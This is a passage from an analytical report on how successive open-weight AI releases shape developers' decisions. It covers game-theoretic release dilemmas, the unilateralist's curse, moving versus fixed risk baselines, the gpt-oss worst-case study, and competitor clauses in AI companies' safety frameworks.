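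Expectations do not affect the follower's choice. Because the model adds the gains together, opening improves the follower's position by 3 points whether or not the leader also opens. With more than two developers, the others' choices matter only if they change who the strongest rival is. The model explains how the releases described by the self-reinforcing thesis could continue even if nobody believed the futility claim. It also suggests that a follower might close its models once it takes the lead, since its rivals would then have more to learn from it.

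These results depend on strong assumptions. Developers in the model know exactly how much everyone would gain, and they care about neither revenue nor misuse. Meta's move toward proprietary models in 2025, when it was behind, is hard to explain without considering revenue. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest a version in which developers are uncertain about the gains and could influence one another's choices through public commitments. That version would bear more directly on self-fulfilling expectations.

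### Why beliefs might not matter

The two-sided result in the worked example depends on what a developer gains by being the *only* one to publish. The table below shows one developer's payoffs, in months, when the example has two developers. Publishing is set at zero because it causes no delay and avoids the losses from withholding.

| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | 12 − 4 = 8 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
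| Developer publishes | 0 | 0 |

This is a trust dilemma, because both developers do best if both withhold, and each publishes only if it is worried enough that the other will. But suppose the only open developer wins every customer who wants to run models on their own computers, and values that at 10 months. Publishing is then better than withholding whether the rival withholds (10 against 8) or publishes (0 against −3). Both developers therefore publish, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer publishes whatever it expects its rival to do, so only a change in the payoffs, and not reassurance, could stop the releases.

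People disagree in a similar way about whether countries should race to build superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does, and argues against it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise argues that a race would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they thought others would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does. The same applies to *p*. A developer that publishes because it expects others to may make them more likely to publish.

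The level of risk can determine which kind of dilemma developers face. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two developers each choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe developer earns 59 if its rival is also safe and 5.4 if its rival is unsafe. An unsafe developer earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but it risks losing everything. When the probability of that loss is below 0.515, only universal unsafe development is stable. Above 0.921, only universal safe development is stable. Between those values, both are stable, and the outcome depends on how many developers start out safe. At a risk of 0.7, for example, these payoffs imply that safe development spreads through a large population if more than about 40 percent of developers start out safe.

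That game is about cutting corners on safety rather than publishing weights, but it has the same structure as the worked example. Expectations can confirm themselves only in a middle range, where the better choice depends on what others do. Developers that earn their money from closed services are probably outside this range for their best models, since withholding those models brings in revenue. The expectation of release is more likely to confirm itself among developers that have some reason to publish and some worry about doing so.

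### When a developer can wait and see

In the worked example, each developer also chooses only once and takes the full loss from withholding up front. In reality, a developer can withhold a model today and publish it the day after a rival does, which makes withholding much less risky.

Suppose the 4-month loss builds up evenly over the year, so that the developer loses a third of a month for each month it waits. If a rival publishes after 1 month, the developer has lost a third of a month and gained 1 month of delay, which is worthwhile by its own standards. It can then publish too and avoid further loss. If no rival publishes, it gains 12 months of delay and loses 4. Withholding is worthwhile in both cases, whatever the developer believes about its rivals, so universal release is no longer stable.

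The expectation of release therefore confirms itself only if most of the loss from waiting comes at the start. This is plausible if the first company to publish wins users who build their products around its model and never switch. It is less plausible if the main harm is that researchers complain a little more every month. The comparison with a bank run is also weaker than it looks, because a depositor who waits too long may get nothing back, while a developer who waits still has its model and has lost only the advantage of publishing first.

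OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 shows that waiting can work in practice.

### Who gains from the delay

So far, a month of delay has counted the same no matter whom it affects. Commey's welfare model, which treats sophisticated adversaries, casual misusers and defenders separately, lets a laboratory with a dangerous model choose among four policies:

- keep access under its control
- give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
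- publish the weights now with safeguards
- publish the weights now with almost no restrictions

Commey compares the policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later years. Commey also applies a one-time penalty to open releases because nobody can recall them.

In a simplified version of the model, the faster adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model, the better publishing looks compared with control. There may then be a tipping point, at the rate

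λ* = *ρ* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*)

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. *θ* is the net loss from publishing if adversaries had no other way to get the capability, divided by the total harm they could do with it. If *θ* is 0.7, a value chosen here for illustration, the tipping point is when adversaries find a substitute at a rate of about 0.82 a year, or after an average wait of 15 months. Control is better if they need two years on average, but publishing is better if other developers' releases cut that to Commey's baseline of just over one year.

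This is a second way earlier releases can undermine the case for withholding, and it doesn't depend on mistaken beliefs. Even a perfectly informed regulator who cared only about the public would switch. Commey writes that DeepSeek's release of R1 shortened any advantage one US laboratory could gain by withholding. For some values of *θ*, however, there is no tipping point. If casual misuse is harmful enough, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

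An open release reaches everyone on the same day, but the tipping point assumes that only the adversaries speed up. Defenders who can already download a decent substitute lose less when the next AI model stays closed, which strengthens the case for control. But casual misusers with the same substitute also gain less from the next release, which weakens that case. The model can't show how these effects balance, because it treats each group's search for a substitute as independent and, as Commey acknowledges, rules out shocks that affect everyone together. It also has only one laboratory and no rivals who respond to its choice, so although it can show how a faster spread of capabilities should change that choice, it can't show whether the choice will cause a faster spread.

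Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs to see how much the answer depends on them. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of cases, a defenders-first policy in 31.3 percent, control in 18.3 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, because all the input ranges are guesses. With wider ranges, control came out best in 32.3 percent of cases, and with narrower ones in 7.7 percent.

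The more useful finding is that, at least over the ranges tested, the harm done by casual misusers matters more than how fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, although arguments about futility tend to concentrate on the adversaries. Control did better in 2.5 percent of cases when casual misuse was least harmful and 38.2 percent when it was most harmful. It did better in 25.3 percent of cases when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 percent when they were fastest.

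Commey also works out the chance that selected defenders protect themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance is

*μ* / (*μ* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline rates, 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a six-month head start succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If the loop doubled the adversaries' rate, the head start would still succeed about 51 percent of the time. Slow defenders are a bigger problem, since with a defender rate of 0.5 and an adversary rate of 4, even a year's head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

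*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) examines such head starts for software flaws in more detail. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it is out. Because the attacker has fewer steps, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. Giving it to the defender first does help. Mozilla, for instance, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

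Landolt and colleagues also leave out rival developers. In their model, attackers stay a generation behind until the laboratory decides otherwise, so the laboratory can give defenders whatever head start it thinks best. Once rivals can publish an equivalent model, the head start lasts only until one of them does. If releases make the next equivalent model arrive sooner, defenders have less time to test and install patches.

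### Openness and close races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version of the loop driven by competition between developers. By openness he mostly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the frontier and the race tightens.

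A tight race takes away the leader's option to pause. Bostrom imagines an AI system that is fully functional but needs six more months of work before its developers can control it safely. A leader that is a year ahead can do that work, but one that is only two months ahead would have to give up its lead, possibly to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. The more developers are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, much as adding a sixth rival changes the outcome in the worked example.

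Bostrom accepts a limited form of the futility claim. If the most dangerous systems are still far off, anything published today would probably have spread by the time they arrive, so early openness may do little to make the final race closer. A developer could then benefit from openness now and become closed later. But Bostrom also worries that early openness could become locked in, through a culture of publishing or promises that developers can't easily break. Each early release might look harmless on its own while making it harder to stop releasing once systems become dangerous.

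Bostrom sees some good in this lock-in. If developers trust that they will share in the benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to cut corners. But if a developer remains free to close its models later, its openness now is not a credible promise to share.

The argument depends on published ideas narrowing the gap between the leader and everyone else. That was a natural assumption in 2017, when most leading laboratories published much of their research. Now the strongest models are closed, and most open releases come from developers behind the leaders. These releases may mainly narrow the gaps among those developers. Large differences in computing power could keep the leaders ahead even if everyone knew the same methods. Openness can remove a leader's option of pausing today only if it shortens the leader's lead, and the evidence that it does so is weak.

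Open models could even make leading AI companies less eager to race, according to a simple revenue model in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* It assumes that a company selling a closed model can charge only for that model's advantage over the best free one. Suppose customers value the free model at 1, the company's current model at 2 and a planned upgrade at 4. The upgrade would raise what the company can charge from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. If a new free model worth 3 comes out, the company can charge nothing for its current model and only 1 for the upgrade. The gain from upgrading falls to 1, so the company has less reason to spend heavily on it.

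However, that calculation uses a fixed upgrade size and includes only one closed company. A real company whose current model had just become worthless might decide that it needs a larger upgrade to survive. So open releases could speed up the race or slow it down, even if they make it closer.

### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful model can become public even if no developer is selfish or believes the futility claim, as long as many developers can publish it and they sometimes misjudge the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each member of a group can take an action alone, and takes it only if it seems good for everyone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

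Suppose that publishing a model would be harmful overall, with a true value of −1. Each of *N* developers estimates this value with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer wrongly judges the release to be good about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.84^*N*

which is about 50 percent for four developers, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. If the release would be good, the group rarely misses it, because somebody will almost always notice. The errors therefore push the group toward publishing too much, even though no individual developer is biased.

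To correct for this, each developer should demand stronger evidence when more others could act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for the case where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. A lone developer should act on any positive estimate. With two developers, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Developers who can communicate can also share information or vote.

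Both this argument and the futility claim start from the fact that many developers could publish. Under the futility claim, this is a reason for a developer to worry less about publishing, but Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a reason to worry more. A developer's own decision matters most when everyone else has held back, and their restraint suggests they saw a problem. For example, the two students at Brown University took the ease of replicating GPT-2 as a reason to publish, but they could also have asked why none of the other groups that had replicated it had published a full-size version.

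Which of the two arguments applies depends on why the others haven't published. If they have had an equivalent model for months and chosen to withhold it, their restraint is evidence that publishing is a bad idea. If they are still training theirs and have announced a release date, the fact that they haven't published yet is not evidence against publishing, and the remaining delay is short.

The curse rests on assumptions that only partly fit AI developers. They read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes the curse weaker than the formula suggests. They also don't act purely for the common good. A company that profits from publishing will publish more often than the formula predicts, and one that profits from a closed service will publish less often. Finally, the formula counts a harmful release as equally bad whether or not somebody else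 would have published the same thing a week later, so it leaves out the possibility that the futility claim is based on.

Another objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks who ignored majority opinion brought about much of what people now regard as progress, and that their own principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias in its favor may have helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its critique on their concession.

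In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. The curse is most serious for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, where there is no such protection. Armstrong thought future AI would meet all three conditions, though the AI of 2016 did not. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is like skipping the drug trials, because later testing may reveal the danger but the copies can't be recalled.

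## How each release changes the risk assessment of the next

Several of the largest AI companies now ask how much danger a new model would *add* to what public models already pose. The answer may change every few months, because each public model leaves less for the next one to add. An assessment of the new model's total danger, by contrast, should not depend on what rivals have published. The fourth link of the loop, in which a shorter lag weakens the case for withholding a model, therefore depends mostly on developers assessing added danger.

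### The case for marginal risk

A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models should be judged by how much they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. An open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet, and withholding the model doesn't protect anyone if people can find the same facts on Wikipedia.

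Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defenses deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

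They checked seven published studies, on dangers ranging from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the danger.

The method does not always favor release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused an open model in this way. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people with no special skills make such images on a phone or laptop, and plausible defenses seemed hard to find.

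The judgment about security flaws dates from February 2024, long before GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits. The same six steps might give a different answer today, which is a strength of the method because it lets the conclusion change with the evidence.

Under the marginal risk approach, restrictions should depend on how much harm a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund independent research on marginal risk and consider further measures where it proves significant. They also warn that some rules would be nearly impossible for open developers to follow, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights. If a government imposed such rules to stop a harm that people could cause just as easily with a search engine, it would lose the benefits of open models without preventing the harm.

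They acknowledge that their method can't settle a release decision on its own. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves the burden of proof largely with those who want restrictions, which matters more because developers can't withdraw an open model once the evidence comes in.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Added risk has to be measured against a baseline, and Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds. A fixed baseline is set once, for instance at the technology available in 2023. A moving baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody publishes a more dangerous one. Chen and Alaga found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

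The choice matters more with every release. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish any model that adds no more than 5 percent to the risk of the best model already public. If the risk starts at 100, then after *n* releases it can reach

100 × 1.05^*n*

The table compares this rule with a fixed limit of 150, which is 50 percent above the starting level.

| Releases so far | Risk | Does the latest release pass the 5 percent rule? | Does it pass the fixed limit? |
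|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 148 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 155 | Yes | No |
| 15 | 208 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 432 | Yes | No |

Fifteen releases can each pass the 5 percent rule and together more than double the risk. A developer could also evade the rule by splitting a large increase across several models. A single model that raised the risk from 100 to 155 would fail, but nine models released in a row could raise it by the same amount without any of them failing.

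Stating the allowed increase in risk in absolute terms helps a little. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add 5 percent of the original risk, instead of 5 percent of the current risk, the risk would still double, but after 20 releases instead of 15.

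*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Each company can reasonably judge its own contribution to the risk to be small, but the contributions add up across the industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody may detect the rise, because developers use different baselines and their results can't easily be combined. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk, as in the table, and singles out open-weight models. It argues that a developer should not justify an open release by comparing it with the previous one.

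The example is a worst case because every release uses its full allowance and defenses never improve. It also does not establish what would have happened otherwise. If a committed releaser was going to bring the risk to 208 anyway, another developer that refused to take one of the fifteen steps would have changed little. The example shows that a moving baseline permits a large rise in risk, but not that the rule caused one.

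*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) proposes a different moving baseline, the best closed models. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass them, standard evaluations for those that match them, and a lighter approach for those well below them. This directs effort to releases that would introduce new capabilities. But open-weight models have been several months behind the best closed models for years. If that gap counts as well below, nearly every open release could qualify for the lighter approach, no matter how dangerous open and closed models became.

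### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025, is the best-documented case of a developer considering marginal risk in a release decision. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe making versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could at biology and hacking, to estimate what a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the weights. They emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are out.

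In biology, the worst-case version of gpt-oss was generally more capable than three recent Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though usually not by much.

| Biology test | Result for the worst-case version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
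| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work from unpublished protocols | Clearly better than the other open-weight models |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the worst-case version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so the open-model baseline changed while OpenAI was still measuring it.

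Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which it requires strong safeguards. The worst-case version scored one point higher than o3 on one biology test in the table, but lower on the other biology tests and on every hacking test.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase publicly available biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier, and said this finding "contributed to our decision" to release it. The Chinese releases had therefore made it easier to justify publishing gpt-oss, much as the August release of a smaller version of GPT-2 had made the full version seem to add little.

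But the comparison with rivals may not have been decisive. Wallace and colleagues also based their judgment on the model's absolute capability. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, holds back models at the High level until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. gpt-oss seemed to fall below that level, so OpenAI might have published it even if no Chinese developer had published anything. The fourth link of the loop requires a model that would have failed its risk assessment without the comparison, and gpt-oss probably wasn't one.

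Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in their comparison. Some results had margins of error several points wide, which makes a small increase in risk hard to tell from none. A developer can't enforce a limit like the 5 percent rule if the limit is smaller than its measurement error. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The researchers pushed gpt-oss to its worst case but didn't do the same with the Chinese models, so they underestimated what people could already do with those models. That error made gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did, but it also means that the existing danger was greater than the study measured.

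They also considered only test scores, and mention ease of use as something they left out. This omission could be important because the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1. Two models with the same score do not add the same risk if many more people can afford to run one of them, and the extra people are likely to be casual misusers rather than governments.

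Their last caveat is that open developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical levels even if no single release is a large step. Chen and Alaga make a similar argument.

### Rivals' models in safety frameworks

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body.

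| Company | How rivals' models could affect its decisions, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might guard a model's weights less strictly if public models with weaker security could do much the same |
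| Meta | Counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's rule goes furthest because its definition of critical risk depends on what other models are available. If two public models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither is necessary for it, so neither counts as critical. Read literally, the rule means a model could stop being a critical risk once a rival released an equally capable one to the public.

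OpenAI attached more conditions than the others. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

That last condition offers less protection when the rival's model is open than when it is closed. If a closed rival has weak safeguards, OpenAI must still keep its own stronger, which limits how far it can relax them. If the rival has published its weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed service would be stronger. A powerful open-weight model could therefore loosen the rules for closed models too, even if no other company published its weights.

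### When matching a rival adds no risk

The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get around it by using someone else's model. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, but they identify three conditions that would have to hold for it to apply to deliberate misuse.

To use a rival's model, attackers must know that it exists and what it can do. Many people use whichever model is famous, and information about dangerous capabilities may not be public. If a well-known company drops its safeguards because an obscure model lacks them, the company may help attackers who had never heard of the obscure model.

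Switching must also be easy. Someone who uses a chat app may not be able to set up an open-weight model, let alone pay for the hardware to run one with a trillion parameters. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one is a likely exception. That exception matters most here because open models are the ones that raise the public baseline.

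Finally, attackers must gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely. One model might be better at finding a flaw in a company's software and another at writing the email that gets an employee to open a file, so an attacker with both could do more than an attacker with only one.

These conditions concern deliberate misuse. Accidents are harder to excuse by comparing a new model with those already available, because accidents tend to increase with the number of users. If one chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second one that gives equally bad advice to different people does additional harm.

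For loss of control over an AI system, the size of the marginal risk depends on how dangerous everyone else already is. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1 percent chance of such an event, a second could double it. With three independent developers at 1 percent each, the total risk is about 3 percent and each developer adds about 1 point. Now raise each developer's chance to 80 percent, a figure from the comments on *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The total is

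1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent

If one of the three models did not exist, the chance of a disaster would still be 96 percent. Each developer can therefore say that its model adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though that model alone would be very likely to cause a disaster. Each model's contribution looks less harmful as the overall risk rises.

A company also has to compare its model with others accurately. Other developers may exaggerate what their models can do, and they often keep their safeguards secret. Even a company's own model is hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. Commercial pressure could push a company toward the answer that lets it spend less on safety.

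This objection is weaker when the rival's model is open, because anyone can download the weights and test them. Testing still takes considerable work, however. OpenAI had the Chinese models' weights but lacked the capacity to prepare worst-case versions of all of them.

### The 2026 versions

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, in 2023, let the company loosen restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The October 2024 version broadened this to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

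In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if other developers didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower the protections it already had in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

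Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
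- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor finds a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, roughly a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Still, the first commitment is one of the clearest written examples of a developer letting its expectations about rivals determine a decision. Anthropic has promised to wait only if it believes that nobody else is close, although the policy adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The promise covers training and deploying closed models, so it is not direct evidence about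 publishing weights.

Anthropic also made it harder to rely on marginal risk without disclosing it. The risk reports it regularly publishes must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk argument, it must describe the comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to win regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

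Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite, but came to think that admitting these limits was better than retaining a promise to pause that Anthropic would probably not have honored. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports. Companies would then repeat the same loop by copying one another's rules instead of models.

OpenAI's competitor clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting that framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the critical level for hacking. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. For biological and chemical weapons, this second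 framework measures how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so models published since then can't make a new one look safer on that test.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). To Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let a company compare itself with open models when it decides how strictly to guard its own weights. That is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing weights if anyone can download a comparable model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to justify weakening the safeguards that stop its model from helping with dangerous requests.

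### Counting models that don't exist yet

A moving baseline normally includes only models that people can already use. Under the futility claim, it also includes models that a developer *expects* others to publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies count their competitors' future systems, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Suppose two developers are each about to finish a model whose release would raise the public risk from 100 to 140 points. If they compare the risk with that from models already available, each release adds 40 points, and both developers hold back. But if each developer expects the other to release, its own release adds nothing to the risk it already expects, so both release. Both forecasts are correct, but neither developer would have released its model without them.

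Limiting the baseline to existing models keeps developers' forecasts of one another's releases from becoming self-fulfilling, though the risk can still rise step by step. This suggests a modest rule of leaving forecasts out of the baseline. Anthropic's old clause would have broken that rule because it covered developers that were merely "on track" to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause covers models that a rival has developed or released, and requires rigorous confirmation. But because it includes unreleased models, it could apply to a capability that most people can't yet use.

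### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

A fixed baseline would stop the slow rise in the worked example, because each new model's total increase from the starting point would count. The main objection is that a fixed baseline can forbid releases that would change nothing. Suppose the fixed limit is 150 and somebody has already published a model at 200. A second developer with an equivalent model would fail the test, even if everyone who wanted such a model had already downloaded the first. Blocking the second release would deprive its users of a useful product without making anyone safer.

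*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar case for letting the baseline move. A company that kept to a 2023 standard could fall behind less careful rivals, and might not be able to sustain that standard without shared rules. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline gradually stops describing the situation people face. But the Forum concedes that moving baselines allow "risk creep", and that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody.

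The objection succeeds only if a release changes nothing, and a developer can rarely be sure of that, given the three conditions about awareness, switching and combining models. The new model might be smaller, easier to use or better known. A reasonable compromise would be to require the developer to prove that its model adds nothing for either casual misusers or experts.

Absolute limits cap the risk itself rather than the increase. Aviation regulators, for example, allow no more than one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. An airline can't justify exceeding the limit by pointing to a competitor that crashes more often. But aviation has long accident records and parts that fail at measurable rates, while estimates of AI catastrophes rest largely on judgment. AI companies therefore usually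 set limits on what a model can do as a substitute for limits on risk.

Companies can also loosen the capability limits they set for themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of safety frameworks, describes a policy that at first ruled out any external release of a model at the "high" risk level. A later version of the policy allowed release if safeguards brought the risk down to moderate or lower. The new rule may be sensible for a closed service, but it would be a poor one for published weights, because people can remove the safeguards.

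A limit on each model's risk would not cap the total risk either, because ten models could each stay just below the limit and together create more danger than anyone intended to accept. A limit on the total would solve this, but someone would have to measure the risk across all developers and decide which of them may add more. Once published models had exceeded the limit, blocking further releases could stop the risk from rising but not lower it. Chen and Alaga therefore recommend preparing to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable, and stating openly which baseline each assessment uses.

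Developers could report both comparisons even if they disagree about which one should decide a release. Comparison with the moving baseline estimates how much one more model would change the risk, while comparison with the fixed baseline shows how much all the releases together have changed it. If a developer published only the first figure, fifteen consecutive reports could each show a 5 percent increase in risk, and none of them would show that the risk had doubled.

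## How each release changes the commercial and political case for staying closed

A better open-weight model reduces what customers will pay for a closed one, so the closed model's owner has less to lose by publishing it. This can remove the owner's commercial reason for keeping the model closed, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year by selling access to a model. Publishing the model would end that income but bring benefits worth $30 million a year from recruits, outside improvements and sales of other products, so the company keeps it closed. If a strong open-weight rival then cuts its access income to $20 million, publishing becomes more profitable, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

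Falling income also makes a company more sensitive to what it expects its rivals to do. While its closed service is profitable, it does better by withholding its model, whether or not rivals release theirs. As its income falls, the expectation that a rival will release a model may become enough to make it publish its own.

### Developers tend to keep big leads to themselves

Habibi, who also studied LLaMA's effect on research, tested whether developers are less likely to publish models that are far ahead of the best open one. The data covered 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects on which random guessing earns 25 out of 100. The regression estimated

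chance of open release = *a* + *b* × (model's score − best open model's score) + other factors

The estimates of *b* were between −0.010 and −0.011, which means a developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model for every 10 points by which the model beat the best open one. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4 to 16 points in the version with the most controls.

In the same version, companies were about 18 points less likely to publish than nonprofit developers with a similar lead. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to publish than other companies, which put them about level with the nonprofits.

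A model's score had almost no effect of its own once Habibi accounted for the model's lead over the best public one. If developers had been withholding models because they were dangerous in absolute terms, we would expect the strongest models to stay closed whatever the competition. But the result doesn't show that money was the reason, because a developer that judged each release by its marginal risk would also consider that lead and would produce the same pattern.

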